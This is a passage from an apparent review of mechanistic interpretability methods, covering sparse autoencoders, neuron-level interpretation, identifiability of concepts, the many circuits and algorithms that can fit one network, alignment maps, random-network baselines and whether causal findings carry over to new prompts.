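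The evidence for division is weaker than the evidence for incompleteness. The second SAE accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and its parts also depend on a sparsity penalty, so there is no better reason to treat them as the network's variables. But a study that reports the NIE of an "Einstein" latent should at least state which dictionary the latent came from. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

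A larger dictionary also makes the fourth assumption safer, but never entirely safe. Relative to a baseline of zeroed activations, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 91.5 percent of the layer's contribution to prediction with the smallest dictionary and 98 percent with the largest. The missing 2 percent may matter a great deal for one rare behavior even if it matters little for average text.

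### The return to single neurons

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In late 2026, several researchers argued that this impression was largely wrong. One advantage of neurons over directions in the residual stream is that rotating the neurons changes what the network computes, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately.

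In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the 90 percent figure depends on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single job.

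Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, use a criterion closer to mediation, which considers both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to questions about a password-cracking tool and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the token "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

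This matters more for a mediation study than the variety of inputs, because a patch removes what the neuron writes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

A neuron with a clear function may not be the right mediator. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so the variable for a fact would be a group of neurons. These groups may also be large, although Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse, meaning that few of them matter for any one token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied that paper's test to 23 open models, keeping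 only the most active neurons and allowing each model's loss to rise by 2.9 percent. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

Others doubt the general claim. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review article in which Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01 percent of leading models' workings is understood. Both sides can be right, because labels for most neurons would make them much better candidates for mediators, but we still would not know how thousands of them combine.

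### Settling for an equivalence class

A researcher can use a method that recovers the variables up to a stated equivalence class, rather than uniquely, and then measure only effects that are the same for every member of that class.

| What the method leaves open | Effects that are still well defined |
|---|---|
| The order and scale of the variables | the NIE of each variable |
| Any invertible linear mixture of the variables | the NIE of all of them together |
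| The coordinates inside each block of variables | the NIE of each complete block |

Reordering or rescaling the variables doesn't change the effect of a patch, because the patch copies a value from one run to another in the same units, but mixing the variables linearly can change it, as the rotation example shows.

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) obtain the result in the first row of the table by training on differences between the activations for pairs of prompts. For example, three of five concepts (the adjective, the color and the texture) change between "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". A sparse shift autoencoder receives the difference between the two activations, without labels for which concepts changed, and is trained to explain that difference with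 as few concept changes as possible. Concepts that stay the same cancel out, which helps because a model may encode many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, and no method could separate all of them at once.

The proof needs four assumptions:

1. Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. The concepts that vary within pairs have linearly independent directions, so there are no more of them than there are dimensions.
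3. The observed changes, taken together, cover every combination of these concepts.
4. For each concept, there are pairs in which it stays fixed, and these pairs between them change all the others. The sizes of the changes also vary continuously.

The first three assumptions identify the concepts up to an invertible linear mixture. With the fourth and the limit on the number of changes, only the concepts' order and scale remain undetermined. For example, suppose half the pairs change only sentiment and half change only topic. The true description then needs one change per pair, while a description rotated by 45 degrees needs two, so the limit rules out the rotation.

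If sentiment and topic always change together, by amounts that vary independently, the true description needs two changes per pair. The rotated description needs no more than that, so the method cannot separate the two concepts. The concepts can be correlated, as long as they do not always change together.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues compared the learned variables with known concept labels in Gemma-2-2B, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match up to order and scale:

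| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Large ready-made SAE | Linear probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The theory predicts the large advantage in the first row. On the realistic datasets below it, the advantage over an ordinary SAE is small, and someone who already has labels would do better with a probe. The proof also assumes that the autoencoder has exactly as many latents as there are varying concepts, a number nobody knows for real text. When Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues used more latents than that, the latents matched the labels substantially less well, although steering improved. Their main experiments use activations after the final layer, where almost no computation remains, so they provide little evidence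 about mediators in the middle of a network.

A model's behavior can replace paired prompts as the basis for identifying concepts. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that judges from a short biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. The model answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but its answer for accountants depends on gender. Gender and occupation thus divide its behavior into four classes. The method assumes that, for each concept, there are two classes where moving from one to the other requires changing only that concept. It also assumes that the concepts affect the model's scores linearly. Under these assumptions, it recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

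In simulations, the recovered variables scored 0.89 to 0.99 on the same measure, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for methods without the assumption. The approach suits mediation because it looks only for concepts that affect the chosen behavior. However, Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot verify the assumption when they don't know the true concepts, which is when they would need the method.

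### Mediators observed through a proxy

Medicine has a similar problem. An antidepressant may work by changing brain activity, but researchers only have recordings of it, such as scans. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multi-dimensional and Indirectly Observed Mediators* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats the recording X as a high-dimensional effect of an unseen mediator Z. It assumes sequential ignorability for Z, not for X, and trains a model to infer Z from the recording, the treatment and the patient's measured characteristics.

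Their proof recovers the mediator's statistics up to an invertible linear mixture (the second row of the table of equivalence classes). It requires the distribution of Z to differ across enough values of the treatment and characteristics. If Z has d dimensions, each described by k statistics, the treatment and characteristics must together take at least dk + 1 suitable values. For example, ten dimensions that each vary in mean and variance require 21 values. A binary treatment alone has two values, which is enough only for one dimension with one statistic.

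The proof also assumes that different values of the mediator Z never lead to the same outcome. No continuous function can satisfy this when Z has several dimensions and the outcome is one number, so the proof does not establish the guarantee for continuous functions in that case.

Recorded activations can likewise be proxies for a concept that the researcher cannot read directly. Unlike a brain scan, which can be edited without affecting the patient, an activation is both a measurement of the concept and a cause of the output. A researcher can therefore check an inferred variable by patching it, subject to the problems of dormant directions described earlier.

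### When blocks keep their causal meaning

Sometimes a concept occupies a block of several coordinates, and the available evidence identifies the block but not the individual coordinates within it. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* whether interventions on such blocks still have a definite meaning. They start from a causal abstraction, a correspondence under which interventions on the network match interventions on a simpler model. In their version, each concept in the simpler model depends on its own block, and setting the whole block sets the concept.

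They prove that this correspondence still holds after any invertible change of coordinates within each block, followed by any reordering of coordinates, provided the record of which coordinates belong to which concept is updated to match. Every other transformation breaks at least one such correspondence.

Two binary variables show what goes wrong when blocks mix. Let x₁ and x₂ each be a block, and replace them with

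y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂

where XOR is 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. No information is lost, since x₁ = y₁ XOR y₂. But setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁, which is not the same as setting y₁ to a fixed value. The first concept also depends on both new variables, so no separate block belongs to it. A study that patched y₁ would be changing x₁ by an amount that depended on x₂.

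A particular correspondence can survive mixing by chance, since the theorem only rules out a guarantee that it will. For example, if a concept is x₁ XOR x₂, replacing x₁ with x₁ XOR x₃ and x₂ with x₂ XOR x₃ leaves the concept unchanged.

When patching, researchers should therefore replace whole blocks and not interpret the effects of single coordinates inside them. Several values of a block may correspond to the same value of the concept, so researchers also need a rule for choosing one. Zaghw and colleagues choose the value closest to the current one. They tested this on synthetic data by training a reference autoencoder and ten others. The reference and four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough to use. Edits designed for the reference also worked in those four, with errors of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.007 in the reference.

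The experiment is a favorable case, because the autoencoders had the same structure as the process that generated the data. The theorem also takes the blocks, the concepts and an exact correspondence between them as given. Someone who had already grouped an SAE's latents into blocks could use the theorem to decide which differences between two dictionaries to ignore, but not to form the groups.

### Is the choice of variables part of causal inference?

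All of these methods begin with a human decision, such as which prompts to pair or which behaviors to explain. On one view, choosing the variables is therefore a judgment that comes before causal inference and that causal inference cannot check. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán similarly argued in 2016 that the question of whether obesity causes death has no definite answer until someone specifies how people would gain or lose the weight, because diet, surgery and illness have different effects. The problem is again with the consistency assumption, because one label covers several treatments.

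"Truthfulness" has the same problem. It could mean making statements that are accurate or that agree with the model's other answers, and an attention head might affect one but not the other. On this view, researchers who use unsupervised methods still make this decision when they choose the data and penalties. Supporters of this view recommend defining each variable in plain language, having people check many labeled examples, and publishing the labeling procedure with the code.

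Joshi, Mueller and colleagues accept that evidence never determines one true set of variables, but argue that what can be identified depends on the interactions a researcher tries. They compare two iron filings, one magnetized and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but bringing a magnet near them does. Similarly, whether a model separates sentiment from topic is partly an empirical question. A researcher can look for prompts that change one without the other and check whether the activations and the output respond differently.

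The reply is convincing about how to distinguish variables, but less convincing about how to name them. In the rotation example, patching along different directions would show that the output never changes along one direction, b, and depends on a single variable, c₁. To call that variable "sentiment", people would still have to read the prompts and agree on what the word means.

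## When many explanations pass the same tests

Even when researchers agree on the variables and every patch keeps the network in an ordinary state, several explanations may fit the evidence. Researchers who present the circuit or algorithm they found as the explanation assume that no other would pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues know of no work on circuits that states this assumption, although many papers report discovering "the circuit" for a task.

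### Two strategies and their scores

A circuit-first search looks for a part of the network that reproduces the behavior, then works out what its components do. Wang and colleagues studied the IOI task this way. An algorithm-first search, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for activations that play the role of its variables.

Circuit error, the usual score for a circuit, is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. It does not test what the components mean. To test this, Méloux and colleagues require a consistent interpretation. Translating a component's inputs into logical values and then applying the proposed logic gate must give the same result as letting the network compute the component's output and then translating that output.

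The usual score for an algorithm is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). It needs a base input b, a source input s and a variable V of the algorithm. The algorithm runs on b with V set to the value it has on s. The network runs on b with the activations assigned to V patched in from s. IIA is the share of input pairs for which the two answers agree:

IIA = (1/N²) · Σ over b and s of [network's patched answer = algorithm's patched answer]

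where N is the number of inputs and the bracket is 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise. In the IOI task, for example, V could record whether the giver is the first or the second person named. If we patch V from "When Alice and Bob went out, Alice gave a drink to" into "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", the answer should change from "Mary" to "John".

### Every explanation of a small network

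Méloux and colleagues tested both strategies on an XOR network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and for each one that made no errors, they listed the consistent interpretations. They also tried to assign the variables of two XOR algorithms to every possible group of neurons.

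| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits with zero error | 85 |
| Consistent interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Combinations of circuit and interpretation | 45,543 |
| Assignments with an IIA of 1, for the two algorithms together | 159 |

The last row leaves out assignments that another assignment subsumes. Both algorithms had perfect assignments, so the tests determined neither the algorithm nor its location.

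A circuit can have several interpretations because its activations can be mapped to 0 and 1 in different ways. A second XOR network has 59 perfect circuits, one of which has 24 interpretations. In that circuit, one first-layer neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. The neuron computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) if we count only the lowest activations as 0, and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0) if we count only the highest as 1.

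Other interpretations differ only in cases that never arise. In one example, the output neuron receives two logical values, u and v, which are never both 0. Its gate could be "not u" or "v and not u", because these differ only when both values are 0. A patch could set both to 0, but the result would describe a state the network never reaches without patching.

Some of the variety is only notation. For the second network, the algorithm-first search tried 56 formulas for XOR and found perfect assignments for four. Two of them are

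¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B) and ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B))

These are the same formula with 0 and 1 swapped on the intermediate variables, and their assignments use the same neurons. The other two formulas are related in the same way, so the network has two distinct algorithms, one of which adds a redundant step. The counts therefore overstate how many different algorithms fit, although each algorithm still fits in more than one place.

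### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks in which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect assignment. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that kept 70 percent or more of the network.

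Training a network on several logic gates at once, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number fell as the gates increased from one to four, then stopped changing significantly. A likely reason is that a network trained on more gates has less spare capacity.

Adding noise to the training inputs did not solve the problem. It reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

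Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell MNIST's handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. Joining any of these to all the earlier layers gives a perfect circuit for the full network. This shows that ambiguity can survive in a network trained on real data, but the part they searched is as small as the XOR networks.

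The number of explanations that would pass the same tests in a language model is hard to predict from these results. Language models are far larger than the networks studied here, which should increase the number, but they also perform many tasks with the same components, which should reduce it. Researchers also test language models on only a small sample of the possible inputs and patches, so their tests exclude fewer explanations than the exhaustive tests did.

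### Why an unrestricted map matches everything

The XOR searches assigned variables to neurons or groups of neurons. DAS allows more freedom, because it first passes the activations through an alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, under five conditions:

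1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer (input-injectivity).
3. In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible answer (output-surjectivity).
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own coordinate, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and every layer has a coordinate to spare.
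5. The network answers ordinary inputs correctly.

The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a randomly initialized transformer almost surely satisfies the second condition, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in models that cannot produce certain tokens, but this seems rare.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time:

1. Give new coordinates to each activation that the layer can receive, choosing them so that any single coordinate identifies the whole activation. There are enough real numbers to do this because the activations are countable. Each coordinate then determines the value of whichever variable we assign to it.
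2. Consider a patch that takes one coordinate from the source and the others from the base. If the two activations differ, no ordinary activation has this mixture of coordinates, so we are free to choose which activation the mixture stands for.
3. Work out from the mixture what the algorithm would answer after the same intervention, and choose an unused activation that makes the network give this answer. The third condition ensures that one exists. In fact there are uncountably many, so each mixture can have its own and the map stays invertible.

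In the IOI example, the map could translate the mixture into any activation that makes the model output "John", whatever that activation normally represents. The map itself then performs the algorithm's task, much like a lookup table. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

### What learned maps can do

Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks as alignment maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They used the algorithm described above, with a single variable for the order of the names. IIA was perfect for randomly initialized models of every size, although these models cannot do the task.

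The theorem does not cover this case, because its fifth condition fails here. The result is possible because IIA is measured on patched runs, where the map can supply an answer that the network would not give by itself. Comparing IIA with the network's accuracy on unpatched runs reveals the mismatch.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. How well each map worked before and after that point depended on its complexity:

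| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout, even before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | becomes perfect as training proceeds |
| Linear | roughly follows the model's own accuracy and is nearly perfect only at the end |

Simpler maps suffice as training proceeds, which suggests that the model comes to represent the order of the names in a more accessible form. But an IIA of 100 percent with the eight-layer map isn't evidence of this change, because that map also succeeds before the model has learned anything.

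Findings about which layer encodes a variable can also disappear when the maps are flexible. In another experiment, a small network received four vectors and had to determine whether the first two matched each other if and only if the last two did. The variables for the two comparisons were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first with linear maps, but non-linear maps gave close to perfect IIA in all three layers.

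One algorithm for this task copies the first vector and then computes the answer in a single step. It stayed at about 50 percent with every map, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for it. In practice, a learned map of limited size will not match every algorithm.

The non-linear representation dilemma is that linear maps may miss information a network encodes non-linearly, but once non-linear maps are allowed, there is no principled way to limit their complexity.

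### Restricting the alignment map

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a brain or machine to implement a computation. Early accounts required only a mapping from physical states to computational states that preserved the transitions between them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts how "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too permissive. The paper proposes causal abstraction instead, which also requires interventions to match. This requirement still leaves open which mappings to allow.

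Their example uses the same matching task. One algorithm computes B₁ (the first pair matches) and B₂ (the second pair matches), and answers yes if B₁ = B₂. A second computes D₁, which equals B₁, and D₂, which is the answer, and outputs D₂. We can translate every state of one into a state of the other, because B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ = D₂. But changing B₁ alone changes the first algorithm's answer, while changing D₁ alone doesn't change the second's, because it translates into changing both B₁ and B₂.

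A stricter standard, constructive abstraction, requires each variable of the algorithm to have its own separate part of the system. Under this standard, a circuit built from B₁ and B₂ implements the first algorithm but not the second. The standard is too strict for a network that spreads a variable over many neurons, so DAS first applies an alignment map.

Linear maps are a compromise. Training curves support them, since linear IIA rises at about the time the model learns the task. But linear IIA sometimes exceeds the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself. The parasite features in Llama show that a little extra flexibility can produce a spurious match. A linear map also does not guarantee a unique explanation, because the XOR networks had many explanations even without an alignment map.

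Penalizing complex alignment maps would avoid a strict choice between linear and non-linear ones. Researchers debated the same approach for probes, which can also learn a task instead of revealing what a network encodes. They proposed limiting a probe's capacity to memorize, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or measuring how concisely it describes the data, but never agreed on one solution. For alignment maps, a study could take a trained model and a random one and report the simplest map that reaches a given IIA for each. A large difference in complexity would be informative even without an agreed limit.

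Testing whether a map generalizes is a more direct way to check whether it is a lookup table. Ordinary test data were not enough for this, since the perfect scores on random Pythia models came from prompts outside the training set. But when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA on the new names was low. The test set therefore has to differ from the training set in a way that matters for the task. Geiger and colleagues also argue that questions about implementation are best studied together with generalization and prediction.

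Generalization cannot always distinguish between explanations, though. XOR has only four inputs, apart from noise, and the competing explanations already fit all of them. Two explanations of a language model could also generalize equally well.

### Comparing with random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons, it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that studies of neural networks often produce similar false positives, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate.

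Its simplest safeguard is to apply the same method to B randomized networks and compute

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If all 20 random Pythia models reached an IIA of 100 percent with the eight-layer map, a trained model with the same score would have a p-value of 21/21 = 1, so the score would not distinguish it from the random models.

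The paper demonstrates the test on probes of the language model BERT. At every layer, probes predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomized copies of the model. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than their randomized counterparts. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already present in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

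The choice of which weights to randomize determines what the test can show. To study how Pythia 160M represents the location of places, the paper randomized the transformer layers but kept the trained embeddings. A linear probe on the embeddings explained about 45 percent of the variance in latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38 percent after the random layers but rose slightly after the trained layers. The comparison therefore separates what the layers add from what the embeddings already contain.

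We can rule out a method that would find an explanation in any network by testing it on random networks, but we can't use this test to choose between two explanations that both fit a trained network much better than a random one.

### Using interventions to choose between explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also gives a general definition of when an explanation is identifiable. A study chooses a set of candidate explanations, a range of questions about the network, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of candidate e is

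L(e) = average over the questions of D(network's answer, e's answer)

The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. If every question is an interchange intervention and D counts wrong answers, L(e) is 1 − IIA.

The paper's example is the OR case again: two components, A and B, each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1. A candidate circuit keeps neither component, one of them or both, and sets the rest to 0. If X = 1 with probability p, the candidates behave as follows:

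| Circuit keeps | Error on ordinary inputs | Output for X = 0 if we set A to 1 | Output for X = 0 if we set B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | p | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full network | | 1 | 1 |

Three circuits fit perfectly on ordinary inputs, one with each component alone and one with both. As with other ORs, preferring the smallest circuit keeps only one of the two components, and here the choice between them is arbitrary. Intervening on one component at a time rules out every circuit except the one with both, which the preference for the smallest circuit would have rejected.

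Adding tests can rule out explanations, but it may not leave exactly one. In the XOR networks, several explanations passed even though IIA already included interventions on the algorithms' variables. The two-component example is easy because we know which interventions to try. In a large network, a backup component may become active only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that reveal it is an open problem.

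The paper therefore recommends restricting the candidate explanations when many of them fit because they are too flexible. If many fit because the network contains several sufficient pathways, it recommends intervening in more ways.

### Claiming only what the explanations share

When several explanations pass the same tests, a researcher can report all of them as an equivalence class. In the two-component example, tests on ordinary inputs alone support the claim that either component suffices, but not the claim that A is the mechanism.

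An equivalence class can still support a specific conclusion. In the second XOR network, the algorithm-first search found 12 perfect assignments for the four formulas. In all 12, the middle neuron of the first hidden layer indicates whether both inputs are on, though the neuron that computes OR varies across assignments. We can therefore assign a role to the middle neuron without choosing an algorithm, at least among the formulas tested.

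This approach is much harder in a language model, because nobody can list all the candidates. A researcher who finds three circuits and reports what they have in common has no guarantee that a fourth would share it. Repeated searches with different seeds and methods make the claim more credible, especially if the searches are designed to find circuits that differ from one another.

### Accepting an approximate match

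Real networks rarely match a simple algorithm exactly, so most studies accept an approximate abstraction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines an η-faithful interpretation of a circuit as an algorithm that abstracts the circuit and whose output differs from the circuit's by at most η on the task.

Allowing some error helps when no algorithm fits perfectly, but it makes the problem of multiple explanations worse, because every algorithm that passed with η = 0 still passes and others may too. An average score can also hide where the errors are. An IIA of 90 percent could mean occasional errors on all kinds of prompts, or complete failure on one sentence template out of ten, in which case the algorithm may still be a good explanation of the other nine.

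Small differences in IIA are also weak grounds for preferring one algorithm over another. If two algorithms score 95 and 94 percent on separate samples of 1,000 input pairs, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the difference. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, studies typically report IIA without any measure of uncertainty.

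### Equivalent interpretations

Sun and Toneva ask whether two models share an interpretation without first identifying it. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Two interpretations are approximately equivalent if the largest distance from any implementation of either one to the nearest implementation of the other is below ε.

Nobody can list all the implementations, so their method, Congruity, samples them:

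1. Make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation intact.
2. Check whether two variants of the same model have more similar activations than variants of different models. Similarity here means how well a linear function can turn one model's activations into the other's.
3. Repeat this in both directions. The score is 1 if variants of the same model are closer half the time, as one would expect by chance, and 0 if they are always closer.

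Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The method therefore detected both the exact algorithm and its broader family in a case where the right answers were known.

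They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the IOI task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, interpreting Pythia 160M is enough to interpret Pythia 2.8B.

That would save a lot of work, but it may not hold for every question about the models. Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia models of different sizes compensate very differently for lost heads on this task, so one model's indirect effects may not predict another's. A few pairs from different families also scored unexpectedly high, which Sun and Toneva cannot fully explain.

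The method still relies on the earlier assumptions. For the language models, it needs a circuit to determine which components it may change, and several circuits may be equally good. It also compares activations linearly. Its definition of equivalence depends on which alignment maps it allows. If it allowed all of them, almost any network would implement any algorithm for its task, by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, and all such algorithms would count as equivalent.

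### Accepting several useful explanations

Another response is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it helps people predict or control what the network does.

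Whether two explanations are equally useful depends on what they are used for. In the two-component example, the circuit with only A predicts the output for every ordinary input. But someone who relied on it to remove the behavior would disable only A, and the behavior would remain. They would need the circuit that includes both components.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that researchers may choose which questions an explanation should answer, but that how well it answers them is a matter of fact. Someone who believes that a network implements one true algorithm can accept this too, but needs evidence that excludes the alternatives. A pragmatist needs less evidence, but must still compare the explanation with a random baseline, because a method can score well on a practical benchmark without finding anything specific to the trained network.

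## Stating and testing assumptions so that conclusions carry over

Even if an explanation outperforms its rivals and a random baseline, it has done so only on the prompts tested. Researchers typically patch a network on a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, then describe the result as a fact about how the model performs the task. This assumes that patching can support such a claim and that other prompts would give similar results.

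### Three levels of causal question

Pearl divided causal questions into three levels, known as the causal ladder. Associational questions are about whether two things vary together. Interventional questions are about what happens to one, on average, if someone changes the other. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened to one in a particular case if someone had changed the other. Evidence at one level is not enough by itself to answer questions at a higher level.

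The refusal example from Joshi and colleagues includes evidence at each level. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations h gives associational evidence, which does not show that the model uses h. Replacing h on many prompts gives interventional evidence about the refusal rate on those prompts. Replacing h on one successful jailbreak gives counterfactual evidence about that run only.

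A researcher can test a counterfactual about a single patch in a deterministic network by rerunning the jailbreak with h replaced and seeing whether the model refuses. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which is too pessimistic for this case. Their concern does apply to looser counterfactuals, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful, because the researcher must then decide which other activations to hold fixed. In a network, the harder step is usually generalizing from the tested prompts to new ones.

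Their procedure asks a researcher to name three things before making a claim. For refusal, these could be:

- **Estimand:** the average change in the refusal rate, over a stated set of harmful prompts, when h takes its value from a prompt that the model refused.
- **Interventions:** only values copied from refused prompts, or also artificial ones, such as h plus a multiple of some direction.
- **Equivalence class:** every explanation that predicts the same results, for example that h encodes harmfulness, or that it encodes a general reluctance to answer.

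Some purposes require a smaller equivalence class than others. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier can work with any invertible linear mixture of the true variables, that steering a model requires the right block of variables, and that editing a fact requires the individual variables.

They also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports, for example when a paper reports a patching result as "the circuit". This count depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", because most of the papers never stated an estimand.

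### When an effect holds on other prompts

Transportability is the study of when a causal effect found in one population also holds in another. The simplest case divides prompts into types. Let e(z) be the average effect among tested prompts of type z, and P*(z) the share of that type among the new prompts. Then

mean effect on new prompts = Σ over z of e(z) · P*(z)

The formula requires that every type of prompt in the new set also occurs in the tested set, and that the average effect within each type is the same in both. Suppose a head has a natural indirect effect (NIE) of 2 when the giver is the first person named and 0 when the giver is the second. A dataset with equal numbers of each has an average NIE of 1. If 90 percent of the new prompts name the giver first, their average is 1.8. If some new prompts are in the passive voice and nobody has tested passive sentences, the formula cannot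 be applied.

A network has the same weights for every prompt, so the effect for a given prompt pair is the same in any dataset. By contrast, patients in another city may respond differently to a drug for unmeasured reasons. The network's average effect can change only if the mix of prompts changes, and the difficulty is finding types of prompts within which the effect is stable. According to Joshi and colleagues, many edits to a model's stored facts fail because of unexamined assumptions of this kind. They leave open whether the conditions for conclusions to carry over could predict, before an edit, which prompts it will work on.

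In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits carry over between variants of the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. In three models, they searched for a circuit on 600 prompts of each variant and tested it on 200 prompts of another. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than chance variation would explain.

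| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Remembering which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A search on mixed data can hide such differences. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the box task, where a score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. A circuit can therefore be highly faithful on a varied dataset even if the model uses several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for them, then searching for a circuit in each group. This is one way to choose the types z, though they treat the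 groups only as hypotheses.

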